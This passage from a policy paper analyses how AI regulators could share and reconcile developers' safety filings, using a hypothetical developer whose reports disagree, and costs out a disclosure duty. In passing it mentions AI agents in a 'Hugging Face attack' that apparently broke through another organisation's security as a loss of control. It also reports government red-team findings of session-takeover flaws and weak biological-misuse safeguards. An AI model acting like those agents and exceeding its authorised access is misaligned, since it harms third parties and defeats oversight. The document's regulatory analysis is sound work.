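Regulators could share evidence with each other without a new duty on developers. Regulators in other fields do this in many ways, from forwarding a single report to accepting another country's approval as their own. Looser arrangements are quick to set up and let each regulator make its own decision. Closer ones save more work, but a regulator that relies on another's assessment can also repeat its mistakes.

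### Passing reports on

The simplest method is for an official to forward a report. Of the three state offices, New York's DIGIT has the broadest power to do this. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists some factors DIGIT may consider before forwarding a report, such as how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. DIGIT must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, but it doesn't have to send them to anyone.

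Even a short report could help another state, because the deadlines differ. If DIGIT immediately forwarded Larkfield's report on the blackout, Cal OES would learn of the incident up to 12 days earlier. It could also compare what Larkfield wrote in the first three days with what it wrote after about two weeks.

California couldn't easily share reports in return, because the "appropriate state agencies" to which Cal OES may send them are probably only California's own. The same limit applies to reports from employees who warn of a danger, according to the statute as published on Counsel Stack. That is unfortunate, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell a regulator that a filing left something out.

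The two states could also compare their yearly totals of critical safety incidents without exchanging any files. California's second annual report and New York's first are both due on 1 January 2028, and the two laws define such an incident in nearly the same words. If California counted three incidents and New York five, officials should ask whether a developer had failed to file in California. The difference could also be innocent, because each total covers only the incidents that officials have reviewed. Matching totals wouldn't show whether two reports on the same incident differ.

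### The encryption warning

Governments also share urgent findings without any of these state laws. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

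Britain learned enough to comment publicly on the findings, but the US government decided what to include in its briefing. It isn't public whether Britain received the companies' own documents or an American summary, or whether the companies also told the British directly. The companies are withholding their methods, and there are obvious reasons to tell few people about a weakness in encryption. The same approach would work badly for ordinary model reports, because each country would depend on an ally to judge what it needed to know.

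The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security could make such warnings more regular. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, so a government that received one could at least ask about the incident. However, TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines. A signatory could therefore send an alert weeks late without breaking its promise.

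### A financial platform for AI reports

Forwarding reports one at a time depends on someone remembering to do it. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. He is particularly concerned about models that developers run internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. These models sometimes have fewer safeguards than public ones. New York is a sensible place to start because its DIGIT office, unlike California's Cal OES, is allowed to share summaries of the risks from internal use.

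DIGIT belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services, so it has ready access to such systems. One candidate is the NMLS, a shared licensing system for state financial regulators. Orrick's *RegFi Episode 64* explains that the system began with mortgages and now also covers businesses such as debt collectors and money transmitters. Under New York's statute, sharing through a platform like this could work in four steps:

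1. Larkfield sends DIGIT its incident report or quarterly summary, as the law already requires.
2. DIGIT decides which other governments should see it, and whether the risk to trade secrets or security is too great.
3. DIGIT places the report in a restricted part of the platform and notifies the officials it has chosen.
4. Those officials compare the report with anything Larkfield has sent them, and ask about the differences.

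States with no frontier AI law would gain the most, since developers don't have to send them anything. But the federal law behind the NMLS protects the confidentiality of material shared with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. That includes state banking departments, but probably not Cal OES or the Illinois emergency agency. The law also may not cover AI safety reports, which have little to do with mortgage licensing. The states might therefore need a separate confidentiality agreement, even if they needed no new legislation.

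DIGIT can also share only what it has. Its file on Larkfield wouldn't contain the European model report, and the platform couldn't correct an incident report that the company never amended. Sharing would be voluntary, so a later head of the office could stop it. A formal rule might last longer. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lists "sharing plans and protocols" among the subjects on which DIGIT may consider new requirements. The phrase could mean either plans for sharing information or a requirement that developers share their plans.

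The federal government has been planning shared systems of its own. Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026) describes a proposed centre that would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director and share intelligence about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure. The executive order of June 2026 adds a clearinghouse, coordinated by the Treasury, to find, check and fix software vulnerabilities, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Both would help a power company repair its software, but neither appears designed to show a state regulator what a developer has said about its own model.

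A common platform becomes more useful as more authorities join. Without one, each pair of authorities might need its own agreement. Larkfield's seven authorities form 21 pairs, and ten would form 45. The number of authorities may well grow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

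### One format for several regulators

Officials can compare two filings much more easily if both are arranged the same way. Drug companies use the Common Technical Document, a format that American, European and Japanese regulators and companies agreed on in 2000. The first of its five parts contains each region's own forms, and the other four contain the summaries, manufacturing data, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical studies. A company can send those four parts largely unchanged to every agency, but each agency still makes its own decision.

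The format saves companies from rearranging thousands of pages for each country, though good figures on the time saved are hard to find. It doesn't guarantee that agencies receive the same evidence. The FDA and its European counterpart both used it in 2014–2016, but receiving different clinical data was still the second most common reason they disagreed.

A similar format for AI could have a common core and a separate part for each regulator's legal questions. The core would identify the model version, the state of the safeguards, and each test with its scoring rule. Larkfield would have to report both its 62% and 8% figures in the same place to every regulator. Regulators would also notice an empty box more easily than a missing paragraph. The European part could contain the tests for harmful manipulation.

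The rules may already be similar enough for regulators to work from the same evidence. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) objects that New York's law adds friction even though it closely resembles California's. The complaint is fair as it applies to duplicated paperwork, and a common format would address part of it without requiring either state to give up its law.

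State financial regulators recently developed a voluntary way to collect the same evidence. In September 2026 their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released common questions and document requests for examining how financial companies use AI. Each state decides how much of it to use, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework For State Examiners*. California, New York and Illinois could also agree on a voluntary template for the quarterly summaries. A developer might ignore the template, but would have little reason to if one document satisfied all three states.

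In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could report an incident once, and the report would reach every authority entitled to it. It would cover personal data breaches and incidents under several laws on network security, finance and critical infrastructure. Each authority would keep its own powers. The Commission forecast that the whole package of digital reforms, of which the entry point is one part, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

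The proposal did not include serious incidents under the AI Act, so reports about Larkfield's blackout could end up in different EU systems. The Spanish electricity company might report the power cut through the entry point and blame Larkfield's model, while Larkfield might tell the AI Office that a faulty switch was responsible. If the proposal included the AI Act, the AI Office could compare the two accounts within days.

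### Testing the same model

Regulators can rely less on a company's account if they test the model together. When the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, each ran its own tests and they published the results jointly. In cybersecurity, the US institute used 40 public challenges, and the model solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, some of them private, and at one level of difficulty the model solved 36%, more than the best comparison model. Two people who each read only one institute's results could have disagreed about whether the new model was ahead.

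Neither institute could block the release, so Anthropic made the decision. The institutes didn't publish an estimate of time saved or lost. The benefit was a broader set of tests and a joint account that let readers see why the scores differed.

The cooperation continued under the second Trump administration. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reports that both companies disclosed weaknesses the institutes had found in testing before and after release. OpenAI described two flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could combine them to take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. The cooperation led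 to quick repairs, but the public learned of the results mainly because the companies chose to announce them.

A wider group of governments, made up of nine countries and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed less secrecy because anyone could download its weights. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Regulators who want to compare safety tests will probably have to agree on test methods first, or they may mistake a difference in settings for a difference between filings.

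Joint tests may become harder to arrange. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the secret federal framework for early access to new models stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, Britain might have to rely on CAISI's results instead of running its own tests.

### Joint reviews with separate decisions

In a joint review, regulators study the same application at about the same time and discuss it, but each makes its own decision. The FDA started Project Orbis, a joint review program for cancer drugs, in 2019, with Australia and Canada as its first partners. A company applies to the FDA and to the other countries it chooses, and the agencies share their assessments and hold joint calls. They can ask one another about a doubtful result before any of them decides.

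FDA staff described the program's first year in *Project Orbis: Global Collaborative Review Program* (de Claro et al., 2020). The agencies received 60 applications covering 16 projects and had granted 38 approvals. Half of the applications to partner agencies arrived within about 0.6 months of the corresponding FDA application. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners.

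That is close by past standards, because companies used to apply to smaller countries much later. But the paper had no comparison group, and companies and regulators chose promising cancer drugs that would often have moved through review quickly anyway. The figures suggest that joint review needn't cause long delays, but they can't show how much time it saved. Orbis probably reduced differences in the evidence mainly because companies applied to several agencies within a few weeks, whereas Larkfield's filings on the blackout would be months apart.

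American and Canadian nuclear regulators have tried a narrower approach with the BWRX-300, a small reactor GE Hitachi designed for sites including one in Ontario and one in Tennessee. Their staff jointly reviewed selected technical questions, such as how the company calculates conditions inside the reactor's containment after an accident, and wrote joint reports. The reports bound neither regulator, because each country has its own licensing law.

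Canada's nuclear regulator licensed construction of a reactor in Ontario in April 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied for a US permit to build the same design the following month, and the US regulator planned to finish its review in about 17 months. American staff could draw on the two regulators' earlier joint work, but they had also spent years discussing the design with the applicant, and the White House was pressing for faster reviews. So nobody can attribute the schedule to cooperation alone.

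AI regulators could copy this quite easily, because they don't need identical laws to study the same technical question. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, California and the AI Office could have asked the same experts whether the model had long-range autonomy. California would still have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required, and the AI Office would still have had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

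### Accepting another regulator's work

Reliance means that a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but makes its own decision. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has had a fast route for drugs approved by trusted agencies, including those of the EU, the United States and Japan. The company supplies the first agency's assessment, and the British regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simpler cases and 110 in others. A full national assessment can take 210 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. These figures are targets and limits rather than measured times, but the fast route could save months.

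The route gives British officials the other regulator's reasons as well as the company's data. Those reasons can matter more than the data, as they did with the pesticide ethoprophos.

Relying on another regulator's work goes badly when that regulator has been misled or hasn't looked closely enough. European regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, less than three weeks after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and relied heavily on American work. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how a key piece of flight-control software worked. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about that software, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. After the crashes, Europe's regulator did the independent review it had largely gone without the first time,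 and took about ten weeks longer than the FAA to let the plane fly again.

Illinois might one day rely on reviews of AI developers' frameworks by New York's new centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in funding, according to The Paypers. Illinois would gain little by building a second centre to read the same published documents. It should still ask which model versions and test results the reviewers had seen, because it could otherwise repeat any omission in New York's review.

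Mutual recognition, where one regulator accepts another's decision, goes furthest. Within the EU, a company with a national drug approval from one member state can ask others to recognise it. Those states normally have 90 days to decide, and can refuse only over a potential serious risk to public health. This avoids repeated assessments, but companies might seek out a lenient regulator.

Regulators can take decades to trust each other's work. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA did not finish assessing all 28 member states' inspectorates until July 2019. Even then, the agreement covered only inspections, not drug approvals. AI regulators have no general-purpose model approvals to recognise, so they could more realistically begin with audits. New York, for instance, could accept an Illinois audit as evidence that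 a developer had followed its own framework.

The table compares the arrangements for which there is some evidence on time or cost.

| Arrangement | What regulators share | Who decides | Evidence on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU single entry point (proposed) | One incident report | Each authority | Forecast for the whole reform package: up to €5 billion saved by 2029 |
| Project Orbis | Applications, assessments and joint discussions | Each drug regulator | Median approval time: 4.2 months at the FDA, 4.4 at its partners |
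| BWRX-300 | Technical reviews | Each nuclear regulator | US review planned for about 17 months; effect of cooperation unknown |
| British fast route for medicines | Another agency's assessment | The British regulator | Target of 60 or 110 days, against up to 210 |
| US–EU factory inspections | Inspection findings | Each side, normally without repeating the inspection | 21 years from agreement to full coverage |

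### Filings that nobody knows to ask for

These methods work only if regulators know where to look. Drug regulators usually do, because companies announce their applications and agencies publish their approvals. AI filings rarely leave a public record. If the AI Office has Larkfield's score of 62% and New York has its score of 8%, each office's file looks complete. New York can't ask for a test it doesn't know about, and the AI Office has no reason to volunteer its score if it doesn't know what Larkfield told New York.

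Secret federal reviews make it harder for regulators to work from the same evidence. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the government could use its early access to new models to prepare cyber defences and offensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private. That may be a good reason to hide the results, but state officials may then not know a review took place.

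Regulators could avoid some of this by regularly exchanging lists of everything they hold, which officials might agree to more readily than exchanging the filings themselves. But secrecy rules in California and the EU could still hinder this, and an intelligence or security agency might refuse to take part.

Even if Larkfield's seven authorities shared everything with each other, they could still miss what the company had told other regulators. If Larkfield had also briefed a ministry in Tokyo about the blackout, officials in Brussels and New York would have no reason to contact the ministry, but Larkfield would know about the briefing.

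## What would a disclosure duty have to say, and what would it cost?

Only Larkfield has a complete record of what it has told every government, so a disclosure duty would have to draw on that record. Legislators could ask for a little of it or a lot, and their choice would affect both the cost and the kinds of differences between filings that officials noticed.

### A list, copies or an explanation

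Under the lightest version of the duty, Larkfield would give each authority a list of the safety submissions it had made to the others, with the date, recipient, document type and relevant model or event for each. An entry might read "10 September 2027, AI Office, final incident report, power cut in Spain". The list would also include refusals, withdrawn applications and orders to change or suspend a model.

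Suspensions could soon matter in the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It doesn't appear to make developers disclose foreign filings, but several of its clauses would be useful to anyone drafting such a duty.

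A more demanding duty would also require copies of the documents on the list. Larkfield could send a copy only when an authority asked for one, or send every authority everything automatically. The FRONTIER Act offers a compromise for reports within the United States. Developers would send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, which presumably only those who intended to read them would do.

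The most demanding version of the duty requires a signed explanation of every material difference between two submissions. For the cyberattack test, two sentences would be enough: "Our summary for New York gives 8%, measured with safeguards on. Our model report for the AI Office gives 62%, measured with safeguards off."

### Settling the details

The simplest trigger is sending a submission to another authority, because its date is easy to establish. Requiring signed explanations is harder, since someone has to decide which differences between filings are material, and that may be hard to agree on. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable one. Legislators could avoid some of the argument by naming differences that always count, such as different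 scores on the same test or different causes given for the same incident.

The list has to include foreign authorities, or New York would never learn about the AI Office's file. It should also include voluntary submissions, and phone calls and meetings about a particular model or incident. Cruise gave one of its regulators only a phone call at first, and a law that covered only documents would encourage companies to call instead of writing.

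Filings with hostile governments are harder to cover. If such a government made Larkfield file a safety report before selling there, American officials would have more reason than usual to want to know. But that country's law might forbid Larkfield to reveal the filing, and the company's staff there could be arrested if it did. One way around this would be to follow the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer that releases a model under national security secrecy postpone its public report if it sent the report to the Commerce Department. A disclosure duty could similarly let Larkfield report a sensitive foreign filing to one federal office and leave it off the lists it gives the states.

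Five years seems a reasonable limit on how far back the list should go. CSIS found that frontier AI rules generally make developers keep compliance documents for a model's lifetime plus five years, and the EU requires ten, so companies should still have the records.

The person who signs an explanation should have read both filings. Otherwise, separate teams could each honestly say they knew of no difference. The FRONTIER Act has suitable wording in its rule for outside assessors, who must certify that their report "is accurate and does not omit any material information".

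Legislators could penalize missing entries as New York already penalizes failure to register properly, with a fine of $1,000 a day. The FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000 a day. If an entry were missing for 180 days, Larkfield would owe $180,000 at New York's rate or $1.8 million at the bill's, and neither sum would deter a company with revenue of $900 million. But both New York's law and the bill also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current registration statement. If the list were part of that statement, a company that refused to provide one couldn't lawfully run its model. A ban on running the model is far too harsh a penalty for a forgotten entry, so legislators should keep it for outright refusals.

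Companies also need a safe way to correct mistakes, or an employee who finds a missing entry may decide it is safer to say nothing. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend incident reports and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements. A disclosure duty could add that a prompt correction doesn't count as evidence of intent to deceive. Regulators should still be free to act on the facts the correction reveals.

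The table gives one workable set of choices.

| Choice | List | Copies | Signed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any submission to another authority, or any refusal, withdrawal or order | A request, or the submission itself if copies are automatic | A material difference between two submissions |
| Authorities covered | All, with a separate route for secret or dangerous cases | Those with which the law makes the company file | The same as for copies |
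| How far back | Five years | Five years | Submissions that an authority still relies on |
| Updating | New entry within ten working days | Later versions follow automatically | With the next quarterly summary, and after an incident's final report |
| Who signs | A compliance officer | A compliance officer, confirming that the copy is complete | A senior technical employee who has read both filings |
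| Sanction | Daily fine | Daily fine | Daily fine, and a much larger one for knowing concealment |
| Honest correction | No fine if the company adds the entry before anyone asks | No fine for replacing a wrong or incomplete copy promptly | No fine for a reasonable mistake corrected within 30 days |

### The bill for four authorities and for ten

Suppose Larkfield dealt with only four authorities: the AI Office, California, New York and Illinois, with the two Illinois offices counted as one. In 2027 it would send each state four quarterly summaries and one report on the blackout. The AI Office would get the framework, the model report and four reports on the blackout, bringing the total to 21 submissions.

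A list would need 21 entries. Automatic copies would mean sending each submission to the three other authorities, or 63 copies.

The four authorities form six pairs, and a signed explanation has to cover them all. Every quarter, Larkfield would compare the three new state summaries with one another and with the European model report, which makes six comparisons, or 24 in the year. The four first reports on the blackout add another six. Larkfield would also have to check that each of the three later reports to the AI Office is consistent with what the three states hold, which adds nine comparisons, for a total of 39.

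If six more authorities had rules like the states', Larkfield would make 51 submissions, and the ten authorities would form 45 pairs. In the table, a list entry takes 15 minutes, a copy takes two hours (mostly to check what each recipient may see), a comparison takes ten hours, and staff time costs $300 an hour. These times and the hourly rate are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

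| Version | Four authorities | Cost | Ten authorities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 21 entries | $1,600 | 51 entries | $3,800 |
| Automatic copies | 63 copies | $38,000 | 459 copies | $275,000 |
| Explanation, every pair | 39 comparisons | $117,000 | 252 comparisons | $756,000 |
| Explanation, against one master record | 21 comparisons | $63,000 | 51 comparisons | $153,000 |

The work of keeping a list grows in proportion to the number of submissions. The number of copies and pairwise comparisons grows much faster, because each new authority has to be matched with every existing one. The option in the last row avoids this because Larkfield would keep one full internal account of each model and incident, and explain how each submission differs from it. Two submissions that both match this account also match each other.

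Even the most expensive version of the duty would cost less than 0.1% of Larkfield's revenue. The burden on regulators might be worse. If there were ten authorities and each automatically got copies of what Larkfield filed with the others, a state office that now gets five documents a year from Larkfield would get 46 more, and a small office might stop reading them. Sending copies only on request would avoid this, provided that officials have a list of the filings to choose from.

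### What each version would catch

With only a list, New York's officials could guess from the dates that their report on the blackout was outdated, but they wouldn't learn of the 62% score unless they asked for the model report. With automatic copies they would have the score, but it might be on page 140, whereas a signed explanation would point it out to them.

| Difference | List | Copies | Signed explanation |
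|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Missed, unless an official asks for the other filing | Visible to an official who reads both | The company must admit it or sign something false |
| Omission | Shows that another document exists | Visible if the other filing has the result | The company must mention it |
| Overstated conclusion | Missed | Visible if the other filing has the caveat | Caught if the company considers it material |
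| Outdated version | Dates give a strong hint | Visible | The company must update or explain |
| Different legal questions | May look suspicious until someone asks | Extra reading | Explained in a sentence |
| The same omission in every filing | Missed | Missed | Missed |

California would also have learned from a list about the incident report that OpenAI apparently filed with the AI Office after the Hugging Face attack, since a list covers everything the company filed elsewhere, regardless of whose definition applied.

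### Objections and replies

No legislature seems to have proposed this duty, so companies haven't had to argue against it, but their complaints about state AI laws give a good idea of what they would say about cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. OpenAI similarly wrote to California's governor in 2025 that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs of compliance.

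Legislators can answer most of this by applying the duty only to large developers, and a list would cost even Larkfield very little. There is also little evidence that the existing laws are unmanageable. Butler (2025), who runs a privacy group that campaigns for state laws, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence AI companies couldn't comply with them. The industry's best-known estimate doesn't refute this, because it doesn't measure the cost of filling in forms. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions.

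Schruers makes a stronger point about conflicting laws. He mentioned online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. A disclosure duty could create a similar conflict by requiring developers to report federal tests they must keep secret, unless it exempted those tests.

The remaining objections are arguments that a developer could make, rather than positions that a particular company has taken.

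In an emergency, paperwork could delay the people trying to fix the problem. The six comparisons between first reports on the blackout would take Larkfield 60 hours, and the 45 comparisons for ten authorities would take 450 hours. The work would probably fall to the same engineers who were investigating the cause. The objection holds for a duty to explain differences, but it is much weaker against the other versions of the duty. A list entry takes minutes. The law can also let the company file its urgent reports first, add the entries within ten working days and explain the differences once it finishes its investigation.

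A developer might also volunteer less information to one government if others could read it. Evidence from older reporting systems suggests that people worry mainly about punishment, so the safest course is to require developers to list their voluntary submissions but not to provide copies. Even a bare entry could discourage some companies from volunteering, because a developer that invited CAISI to test a model might not want to answer a state's questions about the test.

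A well-drafted duty would also avoid the objection that New York has no business policing what a company tells Brussels, because New York would punish Larkfield only for giving New York a false list or explanation. If its officials suspected that Larkfield had misled the AI Office, they could tell the AI Office and take no action themselves. A harder problem is that other governments can copy the rule. If New York may demand copies of European filings, a hostile government may demand copies of what Larkfield told CAISI. A list would reveal much less than copies, which is a reason to prefer it for anything sensitive.

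The hardest objection to answer is that companies would send every regulator the same cautious text. Once Larkfield's lawyers knew that any difference needed an explanation, they could remove the differences by cutting the 62% figure from the European report. The AI Office would then lose information without New York gaining any. None of the three versions would reveal this, as the last row of the table shows.

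Uniform filings needn't be thin, however. OpenAI's joint document for California and the EU uses the American threshold for both, defining systemic risk to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Whether companies adopt the stricter or the looser standard everywhere depends on the minimum each law sets. The European Code requires enough detail that Larkfield would struggle to leave out a major test, while the American states require only summaries. A signed explanation is therefore riskiest when both authorities require little detail.

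### Asking for more in the first place

Legislators could instead widen their own reporting rules, so that fewer differences arose. OpenAI asked California to do this on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to SB 53. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

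The request met some suspicion, since OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI's reading of its safety framework, mocked the company's account of its record but welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still novel to policymakers. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. Kimura thought the new rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that they might also be necessary.

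The legislative session was nearly over, and it wasn't clear that OpenAI could get the changes in time. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed a narrower duty (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that developers should promptly notify an organisation in writing if their models break through its security and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. This would inform the victim, but it wouldn't require the developer to tell one regulator what it told another.

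The FRONTIER Act would widen the definition of an incident further. It copies the states' four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement that a loss of control or theft of model weights injure someone. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

Wider rules would do more than a disclosure duty to fix the gap the attack exposed, because California would get a full report instead of a line on a list. But they work only for gaps legislators have thought of. California could adopt everything OpenAI asked for and still not know that Larkfield had changed its explanation of the blackout in Brussels.

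### One federal standard

Many technology companies would rather have one national law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI supports what it calls reverse federalism, in which states adopt similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. State officials and researchers also see value in similar rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, called harmonisation across jurisdictions "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

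If Congress replaced the three state authorities with a federal agency, Larkfield would file with two authorities instead of four, leaving one pair of filings to compare instead of six. But the remaining pair, federal and EU, would be the most likely to differ, because the EU's rules are much broader than the states' nearly identical ones.

Khan warns that Congress could stop state laws from applying before the federal system works. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the state laws stopped applying immediately, incident reports might reach nobody until the department's reporting system was ready.

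As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would probably have ruled out a state disclosure duty. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that sets a minimum and allows more protective state laws. A disclosure duty would arguably count as more protective, though Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide that. The revision also weakens the case for the bill as a solution to differing state rules, since companies could still face stricter rules in some states.

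A federal law may not come soon. At an event on 1 December, Butler and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said they didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted how comprehensive any legislation would be. The number of authorities may also grow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and suggest that states may move faster than Congress.

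However, states that act may face federal opposition. In February the White House called Fiefia's own frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's. A state that also required developers to disclose foreign filings could expect at least as much resistance.

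### A single body like FINRA

Another proposal would create one national body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and which oversees them under SEC supervision. A contributor to Lawfare suggested the idea for AI in April 2026, Google adopted it in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a version on 14 July. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes how the leading AI companies would pay for it, and cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop.

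If Congress made such a body the only American recipient, it would hold one file on each developer, and American filings couldn't conflict. It could also hire specialists whom three state offices would struggle to attract. But it would depend on the companies for money and information. Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at NIST, pointed out in a podcast on the plan that the body would have to invent its tests while applying them (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*). If it published a pass mark, developers could test their models privately and submit them only once they knew the models would pass.

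A disclosure duty wouldn't catch that either, because the failed attempts would never appear in any filing. A single American body also wouldn't remove the need to compare filings with Europe's. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to trust standards that reflect only the interests of the US government and American companies. The AI Office would presumably keep asking for its own reports.

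### Publishing the submissions

If developers published their submissions, any regulator could read what the others had received, and so could researchers and rivals. Outside readers found the missing pesticide studies, and Form 6-K in securities law works largely because the information is already public.

The most useful parts of an AI submission are often the most dangerous to publish. Developers would redact them, and Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed grounds for redaction are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual audit wouldn't solve this if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan proposes giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted version. The FRONTIER Act requires this for the documents it makes developers publish, and also requires developers to justify each redaction.

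Publication therefore works best for documents that contain few secrets, such as frameworks. For model reports and incident reports, regulators would still need the confidential text, and two regulators could hold different versions of it.

### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor working inside a company could compare what it filed with each regulator without sending copies to anyone else. Two developers arranged something close to this in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access much like its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,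 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

If Larkfield cut the 62% figure from every report, comparing the filings would not reveal the omission, but such assessors would know because they had seen the test results. They could also review a draft before the company sent it, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

But these arrangements are voluntary and, as far as has been announced, don't include comparing filings. The company also chooses who comes in. Fiefia said Utah's legislators were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed assessor and give it unredacted records. At least every six months, the assessor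 would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the report first. Larkfield, with revenue of $900 million in 2026, would probably be too small to be covered.

Khan raises another possibility. With only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

Schruers objected that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure. That is a fair criticism of audits meant to show whether a model is safe. It is much less of a problem here, because an assessor can check whether two documents give the same score for the same test without knowing how dangerous a score of 62% is. Legislators could add that check to the Illinois audit, which begins in 2028, and ask the auditor to list any material differences. The auditor would need to see the European filings as well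 as the company's published documents, and would have to be free to report a difference the company wanted to leave out.
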